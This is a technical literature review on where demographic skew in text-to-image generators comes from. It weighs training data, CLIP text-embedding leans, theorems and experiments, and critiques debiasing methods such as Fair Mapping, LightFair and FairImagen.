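Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, looked at neutral wording outside occupations. They had crowd workers label people in nearly 19,000 pictures from Google's Conceptual Captions, where 64% of the people were men and 35% were women. They then used 4,614 of its captions as prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and labelled 100 of the results by hand. Neutral captions produced 47.4% men and 35.5% women. By skin tone, the split was 54.0% lighter and 26.6% darker.

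The gender gap is small enough to be chance in a sample of this size. It is also much smaller than the gaps for occupation prompts, which fits the idea that short prompts such as "an engineer" exaggerate the gap found with ordinary captions. But these captions describe couples, students and many other subjects, so the difference in topic could matter as much as the difference in style.

### Changing the data behind CLIP

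Comparisons of existing models suggest that training data affects bias more than architecture does. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) tested 131 CLIP models and found that the dataset was the strongest predictor of bias, while architecture and size had no significant effect. Models trained on data that automated filters had selected for quality tended to be more biased. Yet *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models and found that carefully selected data made them better at cases that break a pattern, such as recognizing blond hair on men.

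These results are compatible because the tests differ. Ghate and colleagues measured which groups CLIP associates with pleasant words. Some of their tests compared flowers with insects, where a strong association may just mean the model works well. Neither study measured whether occupation prompts lean toward a demographic group. The models also differed in many ways, so the comparisons can't show what changing the data alone would do.

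In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed the training data. They trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs from WebLI, a Google dataset. Their algorithm removed about 10% of the pairs so that men and women appeared about equally often and gender no longer correlated with any occupation on a list. In one version, it also removed correlations between gender and related things such as computers and briefcases, in case CLIP learned the stereotype through them.

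Balancing weakened the associations between gender and occupations but didn't eliminate them, and it didn't reduce overall accuracy. In one test, SigLIP, a newer model of the same kind, had to match an occupation, such as nurse, to either a picture of a man or a picture of a woman. The researchers measured how much more often it chose one gender than the other for each occupation. Balancing reduced the largest gap from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of photographs, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a third.

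Breaking the extra links helped reduce the CLIP models' general preference for "man" over "woman" on pictures that gave no reason to prefer either word. But it left the models with stronger occupation associations than balancing the occupations alone did, probably because the algorithm couldn't satisfy so many constraints at once.

Switching to balanced data for just the last 10% of training substantially changed the general preference. But the occupation associations depended on how much of the whole training run used balanced data, so a short correction at the end would do little to change a stereotype about doctors or nurses.

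This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers altered the data themselves and the associations fell, which shows that data cause part of CLIP's bias. But they tested words against pictures, as Girrbach and colleagues did, and never connected the balanced encoders to an image generator, so their work leaves open whether a less biased CLIP would lead to more balanced images.

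### The same data, two possible routes

Counting captions and pictures can identify a shared source for the encoder's lean and the skew in generated images, but it can't show how a stereotype reaches the image. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 use OpenAI's encoder, which wasn't trained on LAION, yet counts from LAION predict their skew about as well as they predict the associations in CLIP models trained on LAION. The denoising network may have learned the skew directly from its own training pictures. Or OpenAI's data may contain much the same stereotypes, in which case the encoder could have passed them on.

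Seshadri and colleagues write that they can't separate out the encoder's contribution, partly because CLIP's training data isn't public. Publishing that data would help explain where the encoder's lean came from. But if its stereotypes closely matched LAION's, bias from the encoder and bias learned from LAION would still lead to nearly the same images. To separate them, researchers need to change one while holding the other fixed, for example by training the denoising network on balanced pictures, as in an experiment described in the next section.

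## Theory and a model trained on balanced images

A neutral prompt's embedding can lean toward a demographic group without affecting the generated pictures. A denoising network that learned its training data perfectly would use the embedding only as a label. If 60% of the training pictures captioned "nurse" showed women, 60% of the pictures it generated for "nurse" would too. This would be true however close the embeddings of "nurse" and "female nurse" were, as long as the network could tell them apart.

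The exception is when two prompts have exactly the same embedding, because the network then receives the same input for both and must generate the same mix of people.

Real networks are somewhere between these cases. They learn from limited data and tend to treat similar inputs alike, so what a network learned from pictures of "female nurse" can affect what it draws for "nurse". This effect should be largest for prompts with few training pictures of their own.

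Some evidence suggests that the numerical form of an embedding matters, although it doesn't concern demographics. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained generators that differed only in how they encoded the text. When they averaged the outputs of all the layers of a language model, Mistral-7B, the generator scored 0.731 on following prompts. When they rescaled each layer before averaging, the score was 0.769. The two embeddings contain much the same information, so a perfect learner should have done about equally well with both.

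### A theorem about nearly identical prompts

Kuchlous and colleagues proved a theorem about how closeness between embeddings affects the images. It compares the images a generator produces for two prompts using total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions $p$ and $q$ give to any set of images $A$:

$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \sup_A |p(A) - q(A)|$$

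The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The set $A$ can be all images that show women, so the difference in women's share can't exceed the total variation distance. *SPOT* (2026), a paper about preventing unsafe images, proves the same limit for the difference in the average of any score between 0 and 1. If 99% of the images for "female nurse" show women and the distance between the distributions for "female nurse" and "nurse" is 0.05, at least 94% of the images for "nurse" show women.

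The theorem makes two assumptions:

- **Smoothness.** At each step, the denoising network estimates a quantity called the score, which gives the direction in which to change the noisy image. When the prompt's embedding moves by some distance, the score changes by at most $L$ times that distance.
- **Distinct groups.** Images for "male nurse" and "female nurse" hardly overlap, so the total variation distance between them is at least $1-\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is less than half the smallest share that any group must have for the generator to count as balanced.

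Let $d$ be the distance between the embeddings of "nurse" and "female nurse", and let $T$ be the length of the denoising process. The proof has four steps:

1. By smoothness, the scores for the two prompts differ by at most $Ld$ at any moment.
2. A result from the theory of random processes, Girsanov's theorem, turns the accumulated difference in scores into a limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. The limit is $\text{KL} \le TL^2d^2$.
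3. Pinsker's inequality converts this into a limit on total variation: $\text{TV} \le \sqrt{\text{KL}/2} \le \sqrt{T}\,Ld$.
4. If $d \le \varepsilon/(\sqrt{T}L)$, the images for "nurse" and "female nurse" are therefore at most $\varepsilon$ apart. Since images for "male nurse" are at least $1-\varepsilon$ from those for "female nurse", they must be at least $1-2\varepsilon$ from those for "nurse".

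So if the embedding of "nurse" is close enough to that of "female nurse", the generator will draw almost only women for "nurse", regardless of its training data.

#### How close is close enough?

Kuchlous and colleagues call the closeness they need "an extremely strong requirement". The two assumptions show how strong it is. The limit in step 3 also applies to "male nurse" and "female nurse", and a generator can only draw such different images for them if $L$ is fairly large. But a large $L$ makes the required distance small. Writing $d_{mf}$ for the distance between the male and female prompts, the assumptions imply

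$$\frac{d}{d_{mf}} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2}\,(1-\varepsilon)}$$

With two groups, the smaller required share is at most one half, so $\varepsilon$ is below one quarter and the right-hand side is below 0.24. The distance from the neutral prompt to one group's prompt must therefore be less than about a quarter of the distance between the two groups' prompts.

None of the 12 occupations in Kuchlous and colleagues' CLIP table comes near this. If the vectors have length 1, the ratio is lowest for "firefighter", at about 0.7, compared with 0.74 for "nurse" and 0.94 for "doctor". The theorem therefore doesn't apply to any of them.

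For leans of this size, the limit in step 3 allows almost any result. Suppose 99% of the images for each attribute prompt show the gender it names. Even with the smallest $L$ that makes this possible, CLIP's distances would allow from 26% to 99% women for "nurse" and from 7% to 100% men for "doctor". A larger $L$ would widen both ranges.

Kuchlous and colleagues proved that if a smooth generator produces balanced images, its neutral embedding can't be almost identical to one group's embedding. The neutral embedding can still be closer to one group's embedding than to the other's, so the proof falls short of their claim that balanced images require an unbiased embedding.

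The smoothness assumption is also uncertain. Theorists often assume that the score changes smoothly with the noisy image, but Kuchlous and colleagues extend this assumption to the prompt's embedding. Nobody seems to have measured $L$ for a working generator. Classifier-free guidance would multiply $L$ by $1+w$, so at $w=3$ the neutral prompt would have to be four times closer for the theorem to apply.

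#### Balance without labels

The theorem also uses an unusual definition of balance. Kuchlous and colleagues compare the images for the neutral prompt with those for each attribute prompt, to avoid labelling the people in the pictures. A generator is balanced if, for each group $i$, the total variation distance between the neutral prompt's images and that group's images is at most $1-v_i$, where $v_i$ is roughly the group's minimum share.

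This definition can reject a generator that draws men and women equally often. If the women drawn for "doctor" stood in hospital wards and those drawn for "female doctor" posed in a studio, the two sets of images might not overlap at all, and the total variation distance would be 1 even if half the doctors were women. Kuchlous and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't control which images of a group appear. This wouldn't matter for a prompt that met the closeness condition, because a small total variation distance also limits the difference in group shares.

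### Does equal distance mean equal odds?

The theorem in *LightFair* makes a much stronger claim, that a generator draws two groups equally often if and only if the neutral prompt is equally far from both. If it holds, it would cover even mild leans, and anyone could check a generator for fairness by measuring distances in its text encoder.

The proof starts from a formula for the probability of each group:

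$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(-d_i^2/2\rho^2)}{\sum_k \exp(-d_k^2/2\rho^2)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance from the neutral prompt to an encoding of group $i$ in that occupation, and $\rho$ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. In the formula, a group's share depends only on the distances, so equal distances give equal shares. The theorem was supposed to establish that a generator behaves this way, but the formula assumes it. The formula comes from stochastic neighbor embedding, a method that models the probability that one data point is another's neighbor. *LightFair* gives no evidence that a denoising network generates men and women by the same rule.

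The formula's prediction also depends on the value chosen for $\rho$. With CLIP's distances for "doctor" (0.276 to the male version and 0.326 to the female one), it gives 54% men if $\rho$ is 0.3 and 82% men if $\rho$ is 0.1. *LightFair* lets $\rho$ vary with the prompt, so the formula could fit almost any skew toward the gender whose version is closer.

The proof needs two more assumptions, one of which is that the generator is trained well enough to always draw what the prompt names. For "doctor", this guarantees a picture of a doctor but doesn't determine the doctor's gender. If good training also means reproducing the mix of people in the training pictures, those pictures determine the gender shares, and the distances don't matter.

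The other assumption is that gender and occupation are statistically independent, so that knowing someone is a nurse doesn't help you guess their gender. This is false for the web pictures that Stable Diffusion learned from. *LightFair* defends the assumption by saying that its method generates equal numbers of pictures of each group. But those pictures are for adjusting the text encoder, and the denoising network still has whatever associations it learned from the original data.

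*LightFair* also gives a version of the theorem that allows some dependence between group and occupation, as long as a group's share within an occupation is within a factor of $1\pm\epsilon$ of its share overall, with $\epsilon$ below 1. It reports that $\epsilon$ is always below 0.01 in its own training pictures. But if women were 45% of all the people in a dataset and 90% of its nurses, the ratio would be 2, and the theorem wouldn't apply. This version also proves only that equal shares imply nearly equal distances, while a method that equalizes distances to get equal shares needs the reverse implication.

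Making the distances equal could still reduce skew in practice, but the theorem isn't a good reason to expect that it will, or to treat equal distances as proof that the images are balanced.

### Training on balanced pictures

Neither theorem settles whether a mild lean matters, so the question needs an experiment. Kuchlous and colleagues trained a small diffusion model from scratch on gender-balanced pictures but gave it unbalanced word vectors. Any skew in the pictures it generated couldn't have come from unequal numbers of men and women in the training data.

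The researchers used Stable Diffusion to make 36,000 training pictures, with 6,000 men and 6,000 women in each of three categories: nurses, philosophers and people in general. To keep other differences small, they asked for white people with black hair and gave each category its own clothing and background, such as blue scrubs in a hospital for nurses and tweed jackets in a library for philosophers. Limited computing power restricted the new model's output to 64 by 64 pixels.

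For the text, they used the word2vec vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had studied. Word2vec has vectors only for single words, so they couldn't use a phrase such as "female nurse" and instead trained the model on each picture with three separate words. A picture of a female nurse went with "woman", "nurse" and "person", with "man" replacing "woman" if the nurse was male.

The word "nurse" was therefore paired with images of women exactly half the time, and a perfect learner would draw women for 50% of "nurse" prompts. But the vector for "nurse" is closer to the vector for "woman" than to the one for "man". If the network responds similarly to nearby vectors, what it learned for "woman" should raise the share of women for "nurse" above 50%. The share for "philosopher", which is closer to "man", should fall below 50%, and the share for "person" should stay near 50%.

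| Prompt | Similarity to "man" | Similarity to "woman" | Women among usable images | Share of women | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.255 | 0.441 | 65 of 109 | 59.6% | 50–68% |
| person | 0.534 | 0.547 | 70 of 139 | 50.4% | 42–59% |
| philosopher | 0.290 | 0.176 | 58 of 130 | 44.6% | 36–53% |

All three results are in the predicted order. Kuchlous and colleagues conclude that the experiment confirms their hypothesis that biased embeddings alone can cause biased outputs. But they didn't report confidence intervals, and the ones in the table, calculated here with Wilson's method, make the result look much less certain.

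The result for nurses is borderline. If the model drew men and women equally often, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. For philosophers, the corresponding figure is about 22%, so the result is indistinguishable from an even split. Reliably detecting a true share of 44.6% would take around 700 usable images.

Comparing the two occupations gives somewhat stronger evidence. The share of women was 15 percentage points higher for nurses than for philosophers, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The 95% interval is still wide, from about 2 to 28 points.

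#### Missing and ambiguous images

Two reviewers sorted the images by hand. They removed those with no recognizable person, no identifiable gender or the wrong occupation, then agreed on a label for each of the rest. The paper's text gives 170 generated images per prompt, but the caption of its results table gives 200, so the number of discarded images is unclear. The discrepancy doesn't affect the published percentages, because they match whole numbers of people only if the usable images are the denominator.

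If there were 170 images per prompt, the reviewers discarded 61 images of nurses, 40 of philosophers and 31 of people in general. The discarded nurse images could easily account for the result. The full set of 170 would be evenly split if the discarded images showed 20 women and 41 men, which could happen if the model drew male nurses less clearly. The reviewers may also have been more likely to see a blurry figure in scrubs as a woman. Hiding the clothing during labelling would have reduced that risk.

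#### Drift without any text

The experiment also lacked a comparison model trained on the same pictures with neutral vectors. This matters because diffusion models trained on balanced data can produce an unbalanced set of images even when they receive no text.

Perera and Patel (2023), in *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, trained text-free face generators on sets of 300 to 10,000 photographs, half of men and half of women. With one source of photographs, the models generated mostly women after training on 300 or 10,000 photographs, but more men than women after training on 1,000. With another source, they generated too many women, and the excess grew with the size of the training set. Pal, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Harmony*, found that text-free face generators exaggerated imbalances in age, gender and race.

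More recent evidence suggests that the drift can be small in a well-trained model. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models without text on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. For attributes with a clear boundary, the average difference between their share of the generated images and their share of the data was 0.71 percentage points. For attributes that vary by degree, such as those where many faces fall near the classifier's cutoff, the average was 3.25 points and was sensitive to the choice of classifier.

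The same study found much larger shifts in a smaller diffusion model. Kuchlous and colleagues' model was also small, and they describe its images as sometimes poor, so a drift of several points wouldn't be surprising. Their intervals don't include this uncertainty, because they cover the randomness in drawing images from one trained model but not how the results might change if the researchers retrained it from a different random start.

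A useful control would be to swap the vectors in training, pairing pictures of nurses with the vector for "philosopher" and pictures of philosophers with the vector for "nurse". If the model then generated mostly women for the "nurse" vector, the vector would be the likely cause, but if it generated mostly women for the "philosopher" vector, the cause would be something in the pictures of nurses. Kuchlous and colleagues noticed that their nurses looked much younger than their philosophers, so the categories differed in more than clothing. The comparison would need several training runs and fixed generation settings, since Roos and colleagues found that changing only the settings can change a trained model's skew.

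#### From word2vec to CLIP

The lean in the model's input may have differed slightly from the one shown in the table. Word2vec vectors have 300 numbers, and Kuchlous and colleagues compressed them to 128 with a random projection, which preserves distances only approximately. A standard random projection typically changes similarities of this size by 0.07 to 0.09. The errors for "man" and "woman" partly cancel, but they could still have noticeably changed the gap of 0.114 for "philosopher". Measuring the compressed vectors would show whether they did.

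The experiment tests the broader idea that a mild lean can affect the pictures, rather than testing the theorem directly. The theorem requires the vectors for "nurse" and "female nurse" to be almost identical, and the model had no vector for "female nurse". The closest available comparison is between "nurse" and "woman", whose similarity of 0.441 is far from identical. A positive result would be more useful than the theorem because the leans researchers find in CLIP are mild.

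CLIP also differs from word2vec in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. Its vectors depend on the whole sentence, and its raw gap for "nurse" is much smaller (0.022, compared with 0.186 in word2vec), although the raw gaps aren't comparable because of crowding.

Even taken at face value, the effect was modest. The share of women among nurses was about 10 points above an even split, while the average occupation in Li and colleagues' audit of Stable Diffusion 1.5 was about 45 points from an even split. Guidance in a full-size generator could amplify a small skew. But this experiment gives no reason to think that bias in the text encoding would produce nearly all-male or all-female images unless the training images or the denoising process also contributed.

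### Training with other encoders

Nobody seems to have repeated the balanced-picture experiment with CLIP, or with enough images and training runs to settle the result. The closest later work is by Wang and colleagues, who trained 27 generators with 12 text encoders, including CLIP, T5 and several large language models. All the generators used the Stable Diffusion 2 design and the same 46 million captioned pictures, and each took about a week to train on 32 processors.

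They measured how well the generators followed complex prompts, but didn't report who appeared in the generated images. A next step would be to run neutral prompts through the same models, which would take much less computation than training new ones. If the versions with CLIP and T5 produced different shares of women for "nurse", the text encoder would be the likely reason, because the training images and procedure were the same.

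That comparison would be complicated because the encoders differ in far more than their lean. The version with CLIP followed prompts much less well than the one with T5 (0.622 compared with 0.741). Wang and colleagues also added a trainable layer between each encoder and the denoising network. Such a layer can stretch some directions in the embedding and shrink others, so a small gap between "male nurse" and "female nurse" in the encoder's output could become a large one before it reaches the denoising network. The researchers would need to measure the lean before and after that layer.

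## Intervention studies: changing only the text embedding

An intervention study changes the text embedding that a trained image generator's denoising network receives, but leaves the network itself unchanged. If the images become less skewed, the change in the embedding must have caused the improvement, because nothing else differed. Correlations and training-data counts can't establish this causal link.

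Researchers in most of these studies want to correct the skew rather than explain it. They judge an edit mainly by how evenly the groups appear in the images, so the results are less informative about where the skew came from.

### Steering and source

A simple model helps here. Let $p$ be the share of men in the images for "a doctor". Let $x$ be the position of the prompt's embedding on a scale from female to male, with 0 as neutral, and let $b$ be how strongly the denoising network responds to that position. The network may also have learned from its own training pictures to draw doctors as men, which adds a constant $a$:

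$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bx$$

If 90% of the doctors are men, the left side is 2.2. Suppose the network's own bias contributes 1.8 of that and the lean in the text contributes 0.4. Setting $x$ to 0 removes the lean and leaves 86% men. Moving the embedding far enough onto the female side produces an even split, which removes all of the skew even though the lean contributed less than a fifth of it on this scale.

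Real generators are more complex than this, but the same problem arises in any generator whose denoising network responds to gender in the text. Changing the embedding can change the gender balance of the images even if their skew comes from another part of the generator. To learn where the skew comes from, a researcher has to move the embedding to a neutral point, stop there and measure how much skew remains. Adding "female" to half of the embeddings, or adjusting them until the pictures come out even, shows only that $b$ isn't zero.

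### Moving the prompt to a neutral point

Fair Mapping, the method that Li and colleagues developed, comes fairly close to the first kind of test. They put an eight-layer linear network between Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder and its denoising network, and trained only the new layers. The layers turn the neutral prompt's embedding $f$ into $v$, and each attribute prompt's embedding $f_j$ into $v_j$. For $k$ groups, training minimizes

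$$\frac{1}{k+1}\left(\|v-f\|^2+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|v_j-f_j\|^2\right)+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\|v-v_j\|-\bar d\right)^2}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average distance from $v$ to the attribute prompts. The first term, the consistency loss, keeps the new embeddings near the old ones. The second, the fairness loss, is the spread of the distances, which is zero when the neutral prompt is equally far from every group. Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1. Neither term is useful alone, at least in principle. Leaving every embedding unchanged makes the consistency loss zero, and sending every prompt to the same vector makes the fairness loss zero.

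Across 150 occupations, the average gender BiasScore fell from 0.4466 to 0.3625. That is a change from roughly 95% of one gender to 86%, so about four-fifths of the skew remained. The score fell much further for 20 prompts about temperament or emotion, such as "an image of a gentle person", from 0.4652 to 0.2113, or from about 97% of one gender to 71%. Race scores fell by 14% for occupations and 38% for emotions.

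The consistency loss alone brought the occupation score down to 0.4030, about half of the total fall. This is odd because that loss rewards the network for changing nothing, and a network that learned this perfectly would have left the score at 0.4466. The trained layers probably distorted the embeddings somewhat, which weakened the prompt's influence on the images, including its stereotypes. Li and colleagues also tested Structured Diffusion and Composable Diffusion, which they did not class as debiasing methods, and these scored 0.4141 and 0.4027. So a good part of the improvement doesn't seem to need a correction aimed at gender. For emotions, the consistency loss accounts for less than a third of the fall, and the case for the fairness loss is stronger.

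Li and colleagues report that the measured lean was close to zero after training. If the lean were the main cause of the occupational skew, the images should have become far more balanced than 86 to 14.

However, training equalizes the distances between embeddings that have all passed through the new layers, whereas the denoising network learned what "male doctor" and "female doctor" mean from the original embeddings. The lean is small compared with those distances, so the layers could cancel it by slightly shifting the attribute prompts and hardly moving the neutral one. Measuring the distance from $v$ to the original attribute prompts would show whether this happened. Without that check, the remaining skew is only suggestive evidence of a large contribution from the denoising network.

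#### One method, two opposite results

DebiasVL, a method from Chuang and colleagues (2023), multiplies the embedding by a matrix that suppresses the directions separating pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor". When Li and colleagues tried it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the occupational gender score rose slightly, from 0.4466 to 0.4573. *LightFair* reports that DebiasVL roughly halved the skew in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

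The two tests used different encoders and different prompts, and the second covered only six occupations (doctor, CEO, taxi driver, nurse, artist and teacher). A further trial by Sambandham and Schön suggests another reason. They adapted debiasVL to FLUX.1 and generated 100 images for each of four occupations. The majority gender's share fell from about 99% to 72% for mechanics but stayed at 100% for nurses. A matrix that pushes every prompt toward women would produce this pattern. Across a long list of occupations, it would reduce the imbalance in male-dominated ones and increase it in female-dominated ones, so BiasScore, which ignores the direction of the imbalance, would show little change or a rise.

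#### Projection without a replacement

In *FairImagen*, Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 3. They collected prompts that name a group, such as "a lady playing computer", and computed a projection that removes the directions in which the groups' average embeddings differ while keeping as much of the remaining variation as possible. They then added noise to the projected embeddings. Their fairness score runs from 0 (only one group appears) to 1 (equal shares), and for two groups it equals 1 minus twice the BiasScore.

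The kind of noise matters a great deal. In a comparison of several kinds, the score was 0.136 without the projection and 0.167 with the projection plus random noise in no particular direction. Those scores correspond to about 93% and 92% of images showing one gender, so removing the gender direction barely changed the gender balance. When the noise instead followed the gender direction, with strengths sampled from real male and female prompts, the score rose to 0.455, or about 77% of one gender.

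This is the closest any of these studies comes to separating removal from steering, and the result favors steering. It isn't conclusive, because a linear projection may leave gender information in the embedding in nonlinear form. The embedding must also still identify "nurse" for the generator to draw one, and a denoising network that associates nurses with women can produce women from that alone.

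Two other observations fit this. First, when Fu and colleagues varied the strength of the gender noise for firefighters, the images switched from men to women at slightly positive values rather than at zero. They attribute the offset to too many male prompts among those used to compute the projection, but a male bias in the denoising network itself would produce the same offset. Second, the method still produced mostly men for "a middle ages blacksmith" and "the Pope". Fu and colleagues count this as a strength, since the prompts imply a man. It also means the generator could still use gender cues from the rest of the prompt after the projection.

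Zhong and colleagues also try to neutralize the prompt's embedding in their video method, FairT2V, using male and female anchor prompts as reference points. They report that it reduced gender skew in Open-Sora's videos. As with Fair Mapping, this result helps locate the source of the skew only if the position they call neutral is also neutral for the denoising network.

### Adding a group to the embedding

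Methods that specify a demographic group for each image have produced much larger effects. In an early example from 2022, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting added a direction for a culture to a prompt's embedding, and the images shifted toward that culture.

Sambandham and Schön use the same idea for gender and race. For each group $A$, they subtract the neutral prompt's embedding from the attribute prompt's and average the difference over ten occupations:

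$$v_A = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\left(f_A^{(i)} - f^{(i)}\right)$$

They scale this vector to length 1. For each new image, they pick a gender at random, multiply its vector by a strength $\alpha$ of 1.25, and add it to the prompt's pooled CLIP vector. The generator therefore receives the gender through the embedding rather than through a word in the prompt.

The paper reports entropy, which is 1 for an even split and 0 when only one group appears. In FLUX.1, gender entropy rose from 0.08 to 1.00 for mechanics, from 0.50 to 1.00 for firefighters and from 0.00 to 0.95 for nurses. The paper describes all its test occupations as unseen, but the ten occupations it used to compute the vectors include mechanics. The method was less reliable in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, where entropy reached 0.99 for mechanics but only 0.39 for flight attendants. An entropy of 0.39 means that about 92% of the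 images show one gender, so the measure makes uneven splits look more balanced than they are.

The near-perfect splits for mechanics and firefighters are almost no evidence of where the original skew came from, because the lottery would have worked equally well if the neutral embedding had been exactly halfway between male and female and the denoising network had produced all of the skew. FLUX.1 also receives T5's output, which stayed the same throughout. If that output leaned toward one gender, the CLIP vector evidently overrode it.

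Testing different strengths is more informative. As Sambandham and Schön increased the strength $\alpha$, the generated carpenters switched from men to women at about 0.75, while the nurses switched from women to men only at about 1.5. The generator so has a stronger default for nurses, but the threshold reflects both any lean in the text and any lean the denoising network adds. Separating the two would require knowing where the neutral prompt started on the same scale.

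#### Letting the picture correct the text

Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, adjust the text embedding while the image is being generated. Their method assigns each image a gender so that the set matches a target distribution. At each step within a chosen window, it estimates the finished image and uses CLIP to compare that estimate with "a male person" and "a female person". It then changes the embedding to bring the image closer to the assigned gender. Other terms in the optimization keep the image close to the original prompt and limit the size of the change.

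In Stable Diffusion 2.1, this method cut the gap between the men's and women's shares from 0.85 to 0.26, or from about 93% of one gender to 63%. But it keeps adjusting the embedding in response to the generated images, so it compensates for bias from any part of the generator. It could therefore have worked even if the original embedding had no lean.

#### A fixed shift for every occupation

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, looked for gender inside the CLIP encoder using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few active features from a much larger set. They trained it on the encoder's response to 257,478 short biographies, labelled by gender and 28 occupations. For each occupation, they subtracted the average features of women's biographies from those of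 men's. When a prompt mentions that occupation, the method subtracts a small multiple of this difference at the job word. For occupations outside the 28, it uses a blend of the stored differences.

The edit reduced gender skew in SDXL by over 6%, even though it changed only one of the model's two encoders. But the formula as published moves every occupation away from men, including nursing. Most occupations in these generators default to men, so a uniform push toward women can lower the average skew without bringing each occupation to neutral. The size and direction of the skew for each occupation would show whether this happened.

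### Training the encoder on the generator's own pictures

*LightFair* changes the text encoder itself. It adds small trainable matrices to the encoder, a technique called LoRA, and leaves the original weights and the denoising network alone. In each round of training, the generator draws 50 pictures for each attribute prompt, such as "male doctor" and "female doctor". CLIP's image encoder turns them into embeddings, after a step that emphasizes the person over the background. The training then pursues three aims:

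- The neutral text should be equally close to the average male picture and the average female picture.
- Each attribute prompt should match its own pictures equally well, so that quality doesn't differ between the groups.
- The neutral text should stay close to the average of all the pictures, so that it keeps its meaning.

When someone later uses the generator, the original encoder guides the first quarter of the denoising steps and the altered one guides the rest.

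*LightFair* measures skew with Bias-O, the gap between two groups' shares, which is twice the BiasScore. On the same six occupations, Bias-O fell from 0.73 to 0.30 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.33 in version 2.1. With three racial groups, Bias-O is the average of the three pairwise gaps and can't exceed 0.67. It fell from 0.54 to 0.18 in version 1.5, but only from 0.63 to 0.40 in version 2.1.

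The next table shows the published gender scores as the average share of whichever gender was in the majority. An even split would give 50%, or slightly more by chance.

| Method | Tested by | Generator | Occupations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Mapping | Li and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 150 | 95% | 86% |
| Fair Mapping | *LightFair* | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6 | 87% | 73% |
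| debiasVL | Li and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 150 | 95% | 96% |
| debiasVL | *LightFair* | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 6 | 93% | 72% |
| LightFair | *LightFair* | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6 | 87% | 65% |
| LightFair | *LightFair* | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 6 | 93% | 67% |
| Optimization during denoising | Kim and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 6 | 93% | 63% |
| FairImagen | Fu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3 | 100 | 92% | 72% |

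The two Fair Mapping rows differ too much for fine comparisons. *LightFair* rebuilt the method from its description because there was no official code, and it used different occupations and a different prompt. The same generator started at 87% in one study and 95% in the other.

*LightFair* treats its results as support for the view that the text encoder is a key source of the skew. But the training pictures come from the denoising network, so the encoder learns to adjust for that network's tendencies as well as to correct its own. The method also has a weight that sets the target ratio. The unmodified generator drew about nine male doctors for every female one, and the researchers used the weight to aim for seven to three and for three to seven. Since the method can produce a majority of women, it is steering the generator, and its success at 50% isn't evidence that it has removed a bias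 from the text embedding.

#### When does gender take shape?

Kim and colleagues argue that gender is largely fixed early in denoising, while *LightFair* argues the opposite. Their experimental results differ much less than their views. *LightFair* found that switching to the altered encoder within the first quarter of the steps worked well, but switching later could leave the skew about as large as before because the features had already formed. Kim and colleagues compared edits in the first half of denoising (starting a tenth of the way in) with edits in later windows. Early edits changed the person coherently, while late ones mainly affected local details.

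In Stable Diffusion, the person's gender can apparently still change after the first quarter of generation, but not for long after that. An edit made too late will do little even if the original embedding caused the skew, so a failed intervention isn't always evidence that the text embedding wasn't the cause.

### Changing the denoising instead

A reduction in skew after editing the text does not prove that the text was the source. Editing the denoising also reduces skew, so the same reasoning would prove that the denoising was the source. *LightFair* tested Balancing Act, which leaves the prompt's embedding unchanged. It uses an extra network to predict the mix of groups from the half-finished images inside the denoising network and guide them toward a chosen mix. Balancing Act lowered Bias-O in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.73 to 0.41, better than Fair Mapping's 0.46 in the same test.

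Sambandham and Schön compared their vectors with Concept Algebra, which changes the predicted noise at each step. In FLUX.1, Concept Algebra nearly balanced firefighters and mechanics (entropies of 0.97 and 0.91) but made flight attendants more skewed. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, it did better than the added gender vector for flight attendants (0.67 compared with 0.39) but worse for the other three occupations.

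Other methods edit the cross-attention layers and are harder to classify, because changing the matrices that turn the text embedding into keys and values can have the same effect on a layer as changing the embedding. Results for one of them, Unified Concept Editing, are as inconsistent as those for debiasVL. Li and colleagues found that it reduced the occupational gender score from 0.4466 to 0.3802, but in *LightFair*'s test it slightly increased the skew in both versions of Stable Diffusion.

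*LightFair* reports a Bias-O of 0.30 for its altered encoder alone, 0.38 for a generator fine-tuned by another method, and 0.23 for the altered encoder combined with that method's denoising network. Altering the encoder evidently left some skew that a change to the denoising network could reduce. These scores don't show how much of the original skew came from each part, because either edit may have compensated for skew from the other part.

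*LightFair* also replaced Stable Diffusion's usual denoising network with a transformer-based one. With this network, Bias-O started at only 0.33 and fell to 0.29. It isn't specified whether the text encoder and its training were otherwise the same. If they were, the much lower starting point would mean that the choice of denoising network can more than halve the skew.

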